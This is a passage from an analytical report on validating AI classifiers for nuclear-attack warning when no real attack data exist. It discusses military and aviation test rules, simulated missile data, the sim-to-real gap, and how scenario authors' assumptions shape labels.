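Nuclear engineers have faced a similar lack of data in protecting reactors from cyberattacks. An intruder might feed false sensor readings into a reactor's control system, for instance by replaying old ones. Such attacks are rare and could take many forms. Dahm, Theos and colleagues (2025) write in *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* that it is impossible to validate detection methods without real examples, "especially the false negative rates", meaning the share of attacks that the methods miss.

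The Purdue University team trained its model only on normal data from the university's own reactor. The model uses the recent history of eight signals to predict what the sensors should show next. A second module compares this prediction with the actual reading and flags unusually large differences. Two more modules identify the signals that contributed to the alert and apply rules to distinguish false data from ordinary faults. Dahm and colleagues report detecting the false data with more than 93 per cent accuracy and less than 1 per cent false positives.

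The accuracy figure applies to the replayed signals in the benchmark and is not a general miss rate, because attackers might use a different method. An advantage of the approach is that it needs no attack data for training and can flag kinds of attack that nobody has seen.

A missile-warning service could likewise train a model on ordinary days and have it flag anything unusual, but the flags would be harder to interpret than those from a reactor. A reactor's physics is the same every day, and engineers can repeat a start-up or shutdown to collect more data, whereas missile-warning sensors keep picking up new rockets, wars and sources of heat. Such a model might well have flagged the 1960 moonrise, but the flag would not have shown whether the event was harmless. Dahm and colleagues also say of reactors that an anomaly alone does not confirm an attack.

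Testing requires attack labels even if the training data have none. EASA requires a labelled test set for unsupervised learning, in which the training data are unlabelled. It also limits unsupervised components at first to level D, the second lowest of aviation's five levels of criticality, partly because it expects their performance bounds to be harder to establish.

### What American military test rules would accept

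The United States has public rules on the data used to test military AI. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) applies to AI-enabled systems that the Department of Defense buys through its normal acquisition process, and to the missile defence system, which it buys under separate arrangements. The manual focuses on supervised learning (training with labelled examples) and excludes generative AI. It would probably cover a learned attack classifier.

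The manual calls for four datasets, while EASA has three. Developers use a training set and a validation set, and share an ordinary test set with the testers. The fourth, the independent test set, shares no examples with the others, and the testers withhold it from the developers. It must be "operationally representative" and include both inputs similar to the training data and out-of-distribution ones. It should also grow more comprehensive over time.

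The manual is much more permissive than EASA's guidance about the independent test set, which may contain real data, synthetic data or both. Testers are to base the set on existing scenarios, such as those used for defence planning. An attack classifier's independent test set could therefore contain no real attacks. Test plans must identify which data are synthetic and describe how the training and test data are related, including differences in their origin. A reviewer could then at least see whether both came from the same simulator.

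The requirement for representative data remains a problem. The Department of Defense suggests two ways to measure whether a test is adequate. One compares the test set with the training set, which developers can do even if both are synthetic. The other checks whether the dataset contains the combinations of features found in the operational environment. Nobody has observed that environment for a nuclear attack, so testers could compare the dataset only with another scenario.

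The department's guidebooks give more detailed advice. According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals set out what is required and guidebooks describe how to do it. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes adversarial testing, which would let testers act as an opponent looking for weaknesses. They might find forms of attack that the developers had overlooked, but they could not establish which form a real opponent would choose.

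The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because they are sensitive to small changes in the input and depend on their training data in complex ways, which makes it hard to generalise from particular tests. It recommends supplementing physical tests with formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a system's behaviour. Such a proof could show that a small amount of sensor noise never changes the classifier's answer for a given record, but not that the answer is correct.

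The guidebook also calls on test teams to make sure that requirements are testable, both in principle and through a test programme they could carry out. The ministry's target of a miss rate below 1 per cent is testable in principle, since 299 recognised attacks would support it, but no test programme could supply those attacks.

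## How simulated attack data are made

American test rules allow an independent test set to be entirely synthetic, so the ministry's developers could fill the empty attack class with simulated attacks. American missile warning already has a program for making the images, the Sensor and Scene Emulation Tool (ASSET), which the Air Force Institute of Technology (AFIT) began in 2015 as a model for student research. According to Space Systems Command's *ASSET Powers the Future of Physics-Based Data Simulation*, it now supports the FORGE ground software and several new satellite programmes, because real data are often limited, especially for future threats. Even developers with access to classified recordings report using ASSET for up to 90 per cent of their work.

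### From a scenario to a labelled record

A simulated attack starts as a written scenario. Its author decides who launches, from where and at what targets, how many missiles of which types they use, and how much time passes between launches. The author also sets the season, hour, weather and state of the sensors. To get 10,000 examples from one scenario, the author gives each of these variables a range and a distribution, and a program draws values from them. The author also labels the scenario as a nuclear attack or not before the program calculates what the sensors would record, and the later steps don't change this label.

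The program next calculates how each missile flies. Its acceleration at any moment is:

a = (F + D)/m + g

F is the motor's thrust, D is air drag, g is the pull of gravity, and m is the missile's mass, which decreases as the motor burns fuel. The program updates the missile's speed and position in small time steps from launch to impact. Once the motor stops and the missile leaves the atmosphere, F and D are practically zero and gravity alone determines the path.

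The missile's position then determines how strong a signal reaches the sensor. For an infrared satellite at a distance r from the plume, ignoring the air in between, the ratio of signal to noise is:

SNR = I / (r² · NEI)

I is the plume's radiant intensity, the power it gives off in the satellite's direction. NEI, the noise-equivalent irradiance, is the amount of incoming light that would match the sensor's noise. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) applies the formula to a satellite about 36,000 km up. With an assumed intensity of 10 million watts per steradian (the unit of solid angle) and an NEI of 10⁻¹⁴ watts per square metre, the signal from an intercontinental missile's plume is about 780,000 times as strong as the noise. The signal from the hot airframe of an SR-71 spy plane is only 7.8 times as strong as the noise.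 The calculation leaves out clouds and sunlit ground, so it shows only that sensor noise does not make a large missile hard to recognise. The inputs are also round numbers, which a real programme would replace with classified measurements.

A radar simulation calculates the echo from an object. The echo's strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so an object twice as far away returns an echo one-sixteenth as strong.

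Objects that coast through space after the motor stops are much fainter, and their brightness depends on how they turn. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Simulation and Time-Series Classification of Ground-Based Infrared Radiant-Intensity Sequences*, simulated such objects as an observer on the ground would see them. They divided each surface into small flat facets and calculated every facet's temperature T from its heat balance:

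C · dT/dt = Q(sun) + Q(Earth) + Q(reflected sunlight) + Q(conduction) − Q(radiated)

C is the facet's heat capacity and each Q is a flow of heat. The program adds up the glow of the facets that face the observer, and the total rises and falls as the object wobbles or tumbles. The program then subtracts the share that the air absorbs at each viewing angle.

The next step is to add the background of clouds, land, sea and other sources of heat. ASSET's developers lacked accurate data on how strongly the ground reflects each wavelength, so they used machine learning to make up for the gaps (Menezes, Coughlin and colleagues, 2023, *Modeling EO/IR systems with ASSET*). An image from a physics simulation may therefore contain estimates from a machine learning model.

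A sensor model imitates an instrument's output by blurring the scene, dividing it into pixels and adding noise and defects. Wang and colleagues left this step out, but ASSET includes it. According to Space Systems Command, developers used simulated images to write software for a wide-view sensor before its launch in 2022. The software needed only minimal adjustments when real data arrived, and the command says this saved more than six months. The source is an article about an award for the tool, and it gives no error rates. The case also concerns how well ASSET imitated a sensor, so it provides little evidence about how well anyone could imitate an attack.

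Finally, the program saves the images with their labels. These labels are the main advantage of simulation over recording, because the position of every missile is known in every frame. AFIT says it developed ASSET for uses that need large amounts of data with precisely known ground truth, because such data are impractical to obtain from real sensors.

Real measurements support some of these steps much better than others.

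| Step | Real measurements available | Missing for a nuclear attack |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Known launch sites, estimates of arsenals | How many missiles an opponent would launch, when and in what order |
| Trajectory | Tracks of tests, space launches and wartime launches | Flights of designs that sensors have never observed |
| Heat or radar signal | Recorded signatures of known missiles | Signatures of new designs |
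| Background | Decades of images of clouds, land and fires | Nuclear explosions as present satellites would record them |
| Sensor | Laboratory tests and checks in orbit | The behaviour of a network that an attack has damaged |
| Label | None needed for the number, type and position of simulated missiles | Any evidence for the entry "nuclear attack" |

### Altered recordings and generated records

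Physics simulation can produce situations that nobody has observed, such as 300 missiles crossing the Arctic in view of a satellite that is still being designed. It adds information about what known physical laws imply under new conditions. Developers can also make synthetic data in two other ways, each of which adds something different.

One way to simulate attack data is to alter real recordings. In *An Infrared Sequence Image Generating Method for Target Detection and Tracking*, Huang, Hui and Sun (2022) stitched real infrared images into a panorama and added simulated aircraft with heat from the nozzle, skin and exhaust. The background keeps the irregularities of real images, and developers can choose the flight paths. Developers of missile-warning systems could likewise place a recorded plume over a region where no satellite has detected a launch.

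This method adds new combinations of things that sensors have already recorded, but not the effects that arise only when those things occur together, such as smoke from one explosion hiding the next launch. The insertion can also leave traces that a classifier might learn to recognise. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) describes a check for this in a dataset made by overlaying simulated vehicles on real radar images. The check used further images with a simulated tree or house in the same position, 21 views of each. A detector that reported the tree as a vehicle would have been reacting to the overlay.

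The other way is to train a generative model, which learns the statistical patterns in a set of records and produces new records with similar patterns. Civil aviation has tried this on a large scale in SynthAIr, a European research project that ran from September 2023 to February 2026. The SESAR Joint Undertaking funded the project, and its page *SynthAIr* puts the cost at about €1.2 million and says that a shortage of labelled data, including safety data, limits the accuracy of AI in air traffic management. According to the EU research database CORDIS, one advantage of the method is that it doesn't require an explicit model of the data's distribution. The project produced nine generative models and tried them on six uses, according to SynthAIr's *Transforming ATM Through AI-Powered Synthetic Data Generation*.

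*How we trained aviation AI on data that never existed* (Ruocco, Ragosta and Spitieris, 2026) reports that the best model for generating flight records, built on the language model GPT-2, used data from 1.74 million European flights. Predictors trained on its synthetic records were 97 per cent as accurate as those trained on the real records, and relied on nearly the same factors. In one experiment with American flights, a predictor of departure delays did better when trained on synthetic records than on real ones, though the researchers call this a single result and not a general conclusion.

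They also trained a model of landing approaches on data from Zurich and adapted it to Dublin. The adapted model used only 5 per cent of the Dublin data, about a week of landings, but outperformed a model trained from scratch on the full Dublin set. A missile-warning service might hope to adapt a model of conventional raids to nuclear ones in the same way, but it has no real nuclear attack data to adapt it with.

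Ruocco and colleagues describe all of this as exploratory. They list rare events among the problems still open, and note that their models learn statistics but not the limits of what an aircraft can physically do. The first of these follows from how the method works. A theorem of information theory, the data-processing inequality, states that if W is the world, D the recorded data and G the output of a generator trained only on D, then:

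I(W; G) ≤ I(W; D)

I(W; G) is the information that G contains about W. Generated records therefore cannot contain more information about the world than the real ones did. Generated records can still be useful, as the American experiment suggests, because the theorem does not limit how well a particular training method uses that information.

Two recent papers differ in where their data came from. *Radar UAV/Bird Trajectory Feature Classification Based on TCN-Transformer* (2026) combines a generative model with 9,949 real tracks from a military radar. The data include both drones and birds because the researchers deliberately flew several types of drone past the radar. *Virtual Target Trajectory Prediction for Stochastic Targets* (2025) took its training data for ballistic flights from a physics simulation. The trained model drew 10,000 samples in about 0.27 seconds, over 600 times faster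 than the simulation, which took 178 seconds, but everything it produced about ballistic flight came from the simulator's equations.

### Classifiers trained on simulated flights

Published work on missiles and similar objects relies heavily on simulation, and the reported scores look good. Wang and colleagues provide the most detailed example. Their eight classes of "space objects" combine shapes such as cones, cylinders and prisms with wobbling or tumbling motions. Many missile warheads re-enter the atmosphere in conical shells, so the task resembles identifying what a missile has released.

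Each example is an 80-second record of brightness, measured 25 times a second. The researchers generated 640 examples per class, or 5,120 in total, from 80 paths across the sky. They put 56 paths in the training set, 12 in the validation set and 12 in the test set, so that no path appeared in more than one set. Their classifier was correct on 86 per cent of the test examples. When they added strong random noise, with a tenth of the signal's power, accuracy fell to 69 per cent.

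Separating the paths is good practice, but the 768 test examples share only 12 viewing paths, so the test was small in that respect. Every object also starts at 300 kelvin (about 27 °C) and at the same point in its wobble. Real objects would vary more, and a classifier can come to depend on such regularities without anyone noticing, because the test examples have them too.

*GURU* (2026) trained a classifier of satellite manoeuvres entirely on simulated data. The 200,396 records fall into three classes: no manoeuvre, a raised or lowered orbit, and a large change of speed. The F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, was between 0.95 and 1.00 for each class. The three classes also separate cleanly in a plot in the paper. All the plotted records are simulated, so an artefact of the simulation that differed between the classes would separate them just as cleanly. The plot therefore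 does not confirm, as the paper claims it does, that the data capture real differences and not artefacts.

*Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) concerns prediction instead of classification. The researchers trained a network on 80 per cent of their simulated trajectory data and tested it on the rest. If parts of the same flight were in both sets, the test partly measured how well the network had memorised its training data. The simulated flight begins at high altitude, in what the paper calls the launch and acceleration stage, then descends sharply, undulates and steadies towards the end. A missile launched from the ground would have to climb first. A network trained on this flight would learn the researchers' chosen sequence of stages, which lacks this climb, and testing it on the same simulated data could not reveal the omission.

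### Why ACAS Xu needs no record of a collision

Calculated data can be enough for some systems, such as ACAS Xu, the drone collision-avoidance system that EASA's research project used as a test case. Its networks learn from lookup tables computed in advance. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a table with seven variables. Five give the distance, direction, heading and speeds of the two aircraft, and the other two are the system's previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. For each of 120 million combinations of these variables, the table holds a score for each of five possible pieces of advice: no turn, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

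The designers obtain the scores by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the possible outcomes of an encounter. In its general form, the score of advice a in state s is:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward or penalty, P is the probability that the encounter moves to state s′, and the last term is the best score available from s′. Suppose, with invented figures, that the penalty is 10,000 points for a collision and one point for a turn. If flying straight carries a collision risk of 1 in 1,000 and turning reduces it to 1 in 10,000, the expected penalty is 10 points for flying straight and 2 for turning, including the point for the turn itself. The table therefore lists turning as the better action. The designers built the table from a model of how aircraft move and a decision about how bad each outcome is, so they needed no collision records.

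The table is the specification, because the right answer in each state is by definition the one with the best score. Training data that include all 120 million states are complete, and developers can check a network against every state. This is why EASA accepts entirely synthetic test data for such surrogate models.

Julian and colleagues wanted to replace the table with networks because it took up over 2 gigabytes, too much for existing aircraft computers. Their first network needed 2.4 megabytes and gave different advice from the table in 2.02 per cent of states. Ordinary training preserved only 72 to 74 per cent of the table's turns. Increasing the penalty for errors that could change the best advice raised this to between 90 and 94 per cent. In 10 million simulated encounters, a later set of 45 small networks led to near-collisions about as often as the table (1.45 against 1.47 per 10,000),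 but reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often.

Later work was less favourable. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed whole encounters instead of single decisions, and found the networks unsafe even with perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the 45 networks with the tables. The networks agreed with 92 to 99 per cent of the entries that advise no turn, but with only 57 to 70 per cent of those that advise one. The tables in this comparison have about 450 million states in total, so part of the disagreement may come from a different version of the system.

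An overall average would hide much of this weakness, because most entries in the tables advise no turn. The researchers could find it because they had the correct answer for every state in which a turn was necessary.

Other researchers had proved that some of the networks met certain safety properties, such as giving particular advice in a particular kind of encounter. Boniol and colleagues also found that several of these properties are false for the tables, and they ask whether the tables or the properties should count as the truth. A complete dataset therefore guarantees agreement with a specification, but the specification may still be wrong.

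### What a table for nuclear warning would need

Parts of missile warning could have a table like this. A coasting missile's position and velocity almost completely determine where it will land. Developers could calculate the point of impact for every cell in a grid of positions and velocities, and check the method against test flights. A map would then show whether the missile is heading for a city or a missile field.

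A table for judging whether a nuclear attack is under way would also need variables that determine the answer. Sensor measurements do not determine it, because a nuclear and a conventional missile can fly the same path with the same plume, and one cell would then need two contradictory entries. Adding intelligence reports would solve this only if they established what the opponent's leaders had decided. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a study based partly on interviews with British and American officials, concludes that leaders' intentions are hard to deduce even with high-quality classified intelligence, and that they are sometimes random, impulsive or opportunistic. The study covers political and military crises in general, for which at least some past cases exist.

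ACAS Xu's advice comes from a table calculated using probabilities for the other aircraft's next move, so the system does not have to judge intent. Engineers can observe how often aircraft turn on ordinary flights, but nobody has comparable records of leaders deciding whether to start a nuclear war. Penalties would also be difficult to set for attack warning. Designers of a collision-avoidance system can adjust the penalty for an unnecessary turn and count the results over millions of simulated encounters. A government would have to assign one penalty to a missed attack and another to a false alarm that might lead it to start a war.

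The government could avoid these difficulties by defining what counts as an attack. For example, it might require the system to report one whenever more than 50 intercontinental missiles are heading for its territory. Simulated data could then cover every case, and developers could measure a miss rate. But that rate would only measure how often the system failed to report when the rule required it, so if a real attack consisted of 49 missiles, not reporting it would count as correct. The government would also have little reason to train a network, since it could run the rule directly. Even for ACAS Xu, Boniol and colleagues compressed each 944-megabyte table to less than 3 megabytes without machine learning and without changing any of its advice.

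### How the scenario author's beliefs become labels

Without such a table, the label "nuclear attack" depends on what the scenario's author thinks an attack would look like. Suppose two authors each write equal numbers of attack and harmless scenarios for the same simulator. Both believe that 1 per cent of harmless events involve five missiles, for instance in a training launch. The first author thinks an attack would almost certainly be massive, and puts five missiles in only 0.1 per cent of the attack scenarios. The second considers a limited strike plausible, and puts five missiles in 20 per cent of them.

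If p is the share of attack scenarios with five missiles and q the share of harmless ones, a well-trained classifier that sees only the number of missiles will give a five-missile raid this probability of being an attack:

p / (p + q)

The result is 0.001/0.011, or about 9 per cent, for the first author's data and 0.20/0.21, or about 95 per cent, for the second's. Both datasets use the same physics, and neither figure is based on any real event. Increasing the number of scenarios from 10,000 to 10 million would only bring each classifier closer to its own author's belief.

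When a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles in 1983, Stanislav Petrov thought five were too few for a real attack. He was right that the alarm was false, but one false alarm does not establish how a real attack would begin. A classifier trained on scenarios written by someone who shared his view would classify a real five-missile attack as a false alarm every time.

Testing would not expose the problem if the same author wrote the test scenarios. If the authors exchanged test sets, the first author's classifier would miss many of the second author's small attacks. This would show that the result depends on an assumption, but not which author was right. Averaging their figures of 9 and 95 per cent would give 52 per cent, which is no better supported by evidence than either.

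Balakrishnan and colleagues propose a large simulation of political risks, using partly synthetic data, that would run thousands of times to explore how conflicts might break out. Such a simulation can reveal unforeseen consequences of its assumptions, which planners may find valuable. But the frequency of an outcome across the runs results from those assumptions, so developers could not use it as the real frequency of attacks.

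The two authors' disagreement about limited strikes does not affect most of the simulated data. Their records of a five-missile raid could match in every pixel, with the same launch sites, tracks and points of impact. If one author changed their mind, the labels for those sites, tracks and points would still be correct. Only the mix of scenarios and the judgement that a raid was a nuclear attack would have to change.

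## How simulated data are checked against reality

A simulator can fill the empty attack class with as many examples as the ministry wants, but the independent reviewer has to judge how closely they resemble real attacks. The US armed forces have rules for judging any simulation this way, because they often rely on simulated results when a real test would be too large or too dangerous.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

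The Department of Defense (DoD) divides the judgement into three steps, defined in DoD Instruction 5000.61 (2024).

Verification checks whether a simulation matches its developers' description of it. If they specified that the infrared signal from a missile plume weakens with the square of the distance, they can double the distance in the program and check that the signal falls to a quarter. The program would pass this check even if they had assumed the wrong brightness for the plume.

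Validation compares the simulation with the real world as closely as the intended use requires. The standard of comparison is the "referent", which DoD defines as a codified body of knowledge about the thing being simulated. For a plume, the referent can be recordings of real launches. Under this definition, a referent does not have to consist of measurements, so intelligence assessments could serve as the referent for an attack scenario.

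Accreditation compares the evidence from the first two steps with criteria for one particular use. The responsible organisation then certifies the simulation for that use or refuses to. An image generator accredited for testing launch detection would need separate accreditation for testing attack assessment.

DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) covers simulations that replace real tests. It prohibits validating a simulation with the data used to create, fit or train it. If engineers adjusted a plume model until it matched 40 recorded launches, they would need data from other launches to validate it.

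The manual also covers conditions for which no real data exist. Testers can compare the simulation with a more detailed one, vary its inputs to see which matter most, or ask experts to review it. They can split it into parts and validate each part and the connections between parts. They can also use physical laws to extrapolate from conditions with data to conditions without, provided they quantify the uncertainty. DoD warns that in some cases the lack of real data may still prevent accreditation.

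These options would help check much of a simulated attack. Gravity acts the same way on a missile in a large attack as on one launched alone, so testers can extrapolate flight paths from single launches with confidence. They can't extrapolate how many missiles an opponent would launch, or why, in the same way, because no physical law determines those choices.

The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a simulation represents foreign forces correctly. It also supplies analysts to a joint team with the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E). According to DOT&E, the team builds threat models from intelligence analysis. The same intelligence could therefore be used both to build a simulated attack and to validate it. This matters more for an opponent's plan of attack than for a missile's speed, which radar tracks can confirm.

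### How missile defence relies on simulation

Missile defence has a similar problem. The US Missile Defense Agency can fire interceptors at a few target missiles, but it cannot stage an attack by hundreds. It therefore checks its simulations against flight tests and uses the simulations to study larger attacks.

Defense Daily describes a trial of this method, in which the agency reconstructed a flight test called FTX-03 at its ground test centre to help validate its simulations. In such a reconstruction, engineers run the simulation under the conditions of the real flight and compare the results with the flight records. If the simulated radar found the target ten seconds later than the real one did, they would know that part of the model was wrong.

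Some tests combine real and simulated parts. In June 2025 a new long-range radar tracked a real target representing an intercontinental missile, and the defence system then simulated the interception. The agency also collected data that year from two test launches by Air Force Global Strike Command, which operates the American land-based intercontinental missiles. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter of DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), describes these events.

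DOT&E reports that independent accreditation of the agency's models has sped up, but it does not list the models that passed. In September 2025 the agency completed two sets of official simulation runs for a ship-based defence against missiles in the last part of their flight. DoD normally requires accreditation before such runs, so these simulations were presumably accredited, unless DOT&E granted a waiver.

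DOT&E names two significant gaps. Nobody has yet validated the models of debris from interceptions, and the Patriot air defence system has no accredited model. The agency was also developing a detailed digital simulation of the whole missile defence system, but withdrew the funding in fiscal year 2024 and did not restore it in 2025. In DOT&E's view, nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without such a tool.

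These problems have lasted for years. In its fiscal year 2024 report, DOT&E already listed the need for an adequate, accredited set of simulations among the five main challenges, and said the list had not changed from the year before.

One reason is a shortage of suitable flight tests. According to DOT&E, the agency often designs them to demonstrate a new capability rather than to reproduce realistic combat. Flight tests, ground tests and simulations have covered too few raid sizes and too few kinds of countermeasures and debris. Opponents develop missiles faster than the agency can build targets and models to represent them. In December 2024, DOT&E rejected the agency's test plan because it lacked the resources for future flight tests.

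Recent wars have supplied some of the missing data. The agency analysed how its systems performed in real attacks, and DOT&E considers this analysis highly valuable for improving software and deciding what to add to the tests. But DOT&E does not have access to the US Army's data on Patriot's performance in Ukraine. An independent reviewer of a warning classifier could also lack access to real records, even where they exist.

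Missile-warning testing already uses simulation. In April and May 2025, the Space Force used it to test an early-warning radar in Alaska after an upgrade to how the radar classifies objects. The public report lists the test but gives no result.

Simulations of missile defence are easier to check than simulations of attack assessment, because engineers can launch a target, try to hit it and compare the outcome with the simulation's prediction. Even so, DOT&E says the homeland defence system has demonstrated only that it can stop a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures. Flight tests cannot show whether an attack assessment simulation correctly identifies which raids are nuclear attacks.

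### Gaps measured in civil work

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when a model trained on simulated data is applied to real data. Researchers in civilian fields can measure it because they have real examples to test on.

*Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes training a detector to find runways in images from an aircraft's camera. The researchers had 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports and generated 10,000 more with the flight simulator X-Plane, half of them set at night. They tested the detector on 200 real daytime and 200 real night images from eight airports not in the training data. The score is average precision, a measure like the one in the stop-sign example, with a maximum of 100.

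| Training images | Score on real daytime images | Score on real night images |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real, all daytime | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| 10,000 simulated, half at night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both sets together | 66.8 | 43.4 |

In daylight, simulated images were almost as useful as real ones. Chigot and colleagues suggest that a similar result, obtained without night images, may be due to the detector's earlier training on a large public collection of real photographs. At night, simulated images made up for much of the missing real data, although the score stayed well below the daytime one.

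The night results are the closest parallel here to an attack class without real examples. Adding 1,000 real daytime images to the simulated ones raised the daytime score by 9 points, but the night score by only 0.2. Real records of single launches might likewise improve a classifier on single launches but not on a mass attack. The researchers also needed 200 real night images to measure how well the simulated ones had worked.

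Other studies measure the gap between simulated and real images more directly. *SynthRender and I-AsSET* (2026) reports on industrial-part detectors trained on 4,000 synthetic images. For the two best models, the gap was about 4 to 7 points on a lenient measure and 14 to 16 on one that requires more precise outlines. Adding five real images raised the lenient score above 98 per cent.

*Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) describes a test in which researchers rebuilt recorded driving scenes in a simulator and gave both versions to a detector trained on real recordings. The detector scored 52.2 on the real clips and 24.8 on the simulated copies. Further processing to make the copies look more realistic raised the second score to 32.0. Testers with only the simulated clips would have badly underestimated this detector, and they could overestimate one trained on simulated clips.

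A few real examples often help far more than one would expect from so few. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review by Dutch and Swedish defence researchers, suggests that a model trained on synthetic images may learn to recognise artefacts of the simulation, and that real images correct this. The review treats the cause as an open question.

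The amount of real data developers need varies by task. *Sim-to-Real Fruit Detection Using Synthetic Data* (Hutter-Mironovova, 2026) compared training on 50 or 100 real photographs with training on 1,000 or 5,000 synthetic images. The models trained only on real photographs were the most accurate, and those trained on both kinds came close. When the fruit and background changed, every model did worse, but the models trained on both kinds were more robust.

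The choice of test data can also change which model looks best. *How Real is CARLAs Dynamic Vision Sensor?* (2025) compares seven traffic detectors trained on different mixtures of real and simulated recordings. On the validation data, balanced mixtures did best and the model trained mostly on real data did much worse. On entirely real test data, performance rose roughly with the share of real training data. Developers who had only the validation data would have chosen a balanced mixture instead of one with more real data.

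None of these figures can predict the gap for infrared records of missiles, because the sensors and tasks are too different. Hofmeijer and colleagues add that developers may never close the gap completely, since they cannot anticipate every way reality varies.

### A limit on the error in reality

A theorem shows what developers would need to know to predict real performance from simulated tests. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues proved it in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). For a classifier that chooses between two categories, it states:

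real error ≤ simulated error + D + λ

The simulated error is the share of simulated examples that the classifier gets wrong. D is a distance between the simulated and real data. Two rules that this type of model could learn may disagree with each other at different rates on simulated and real data. D is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair of such rules, so it lies between 0 and 1.

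The remaining term, λ, is the lowest sum of error on simulated data and error on real data that any single rule of this type could achieve. It is large when the same record should have one label in the simulation and another in reality, because no rule can be right about both.

To prove the bound, let h be the trained classifier and h* the rule with the lowest total error. On real data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on real data exceeds their rate on simulated data by at most D. On simulated data, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The bound is therefore the sum of h*'s error rate on real data, D, and the error rates of h and h* on simulated data.

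Developers can estimate D without labels by training a second classifier to tell simulated records from real ones, similar to the distribution discriminator that EASA describes. If the best such classifier correctly identifies a share a of the records in an equal mixture, D is roughly 2a − 1. An accuracy of 55 per cent, hardly better than guessing, gives a D of about 0.10. If the simulated error is 2 per cent and λ is 3 per cent, the real error is then at most about 15 per cent.

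If the second classifier can always tell simulated data from real data, D is 1 and the bound exceeds 100 per cent, so it gives no information. The first classifier may still work well, because the differences may not affect its task. A large D therefore means only that developers cannot rely on the score from simulated data alone.

A warning service can estimate D for single launches from real records, and it has labels that help it estimate λ. It has no such records or labels for nuclear attacks, so the second classifier would have no real attacks to compare with the simulated ones, and D could be anything from 0 to 1.

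Measuring D over everything the sensors record would not solve this problem. Suppose the match were close enough for the developers to limit the overall error to 1 per cent. If one event in a million were an attack, a classifier that missed every attack would add only one in a million to its overall error and easily stay within the limit. The developers would have to apply the theorem to attacks alone. The real error would then be the miss rate, and D would again be unknown because there are no real attack data to measure it with.

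### When one simulator supplies both training and test data

If the training and test attacks come from the same simulator, the test measures only the classifier's error on that simulator's attacks. Suppose the simulator launches the missiles in every attack at exactly equal intervals, and nobody has noticed this simplification. The classifier could learn to recognise attacks by this regularity and pass every test. After 299 successes, the testers could put its miss rate below 1 per cent, and after 3 million, below one in a million. But the classifier might still miss every real attack with irregular launches.

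DoD's distinction between two kinds of uncertainty explains this result. Statistical uncertainty comes from random effects and shrinks as testers collect more samples. Systematic uncertainty comes from a constant, unknown error, such as the equal intervals, and collecting more samples does not reduce it.

*Sufficiency of training data*, guidance by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson from a safety programme at the University of York, recommends generating the data for final verification independently of the training data. It allows either set to come from a synthetic environment. For simulated attacks, running the same program again with new random numbers would not be enough to make the two sets independent.

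Using a second simulator is a stronger check. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) assembled about 110,000 runway images from five sources, including satellite-image services and flight simulators. They put different airports in the training and test sets to prevent leakage, and trained detectors on one, four or all five sources.

A detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on new X-Plane images but poorly on images from every other source. Testing it only on X-Plane images would have missed this failure. Detectors trained on four of the five sources performed almost as well as the one trained on all five, even on the source left out of their training. Training on several simulators can therefore prepare a model for a simulator it has not seen.

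Simulators can also share weaknesses. Detectors trained on images from ArcGIS or Bing Maps worked reasonably well on each other's images, which Bougacha and colleagues attribute to the two services laying flat satellite pictures over the terrain in a similar way. Two missile simulators built by different companies could likewise share errors if both used the same measurements of plumes or the same intelligence about an opponent's plans.

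Even disagreement between simulators is hard to interpret. Chigot and colleagues also used X-Plane, and their simulated images worked well for real daytime runways. The studies used different detectors and images, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a model can fail on other simulators and still work in reality. All the tests that Bougacha and colleagues report use rendered images, so they cannot show whether a model that fails on another simulator would also fail on real images.

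Developers can also train the classifier on data simulated with one model of plumes and one of clouds, then test it on data simulated with different models. If performance fell sharply, the classifier must have depended on details of the first models. If performance held up, that would be evidence that small errors in the plume and cloud models matter little, but the test would give no evidence about effects missing from every model.

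The best available check is to reconstruct real single launches in the simulator, with the same site, hour, weather and satellite position, and compare the simulated data with the recordings. Developers can repeat this for hundreds of launches and then for conventional salvos, reserving some that were not used to adjust the simulator. This would validate the simulated plumes, flight paths, backgrounds and sensors against measurements.

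| Test data | Errors the test can reveal | Errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| New attacks from the same simulator | Memorising of particular training examples | Any mistaken assumption in the simulator |
| Attacks from a second simulator | Dependence on artefacts of the first | Assumptions that both simulators share |
| Attacks with held-out physics | Dependence on one model of plumes or clouds | Effects missing from every model |
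| Real single launches and their reconstructions | Errors in plumes, flight paths, backgrounds and sensors | Errors in the size, timing and purpose of an attack |

Validating each part of a simulation does not establish that the parts work correctly together. In a large attack, tracks would cross, debris would clutter the radar picture, and some sensors might fail. DoD therefore asks testers to validate the connections between the parts as well. This can be difficult even for a purely physical effect, as the unvalidated debris models in missile defence show.

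### The dispute over simulating rare wars

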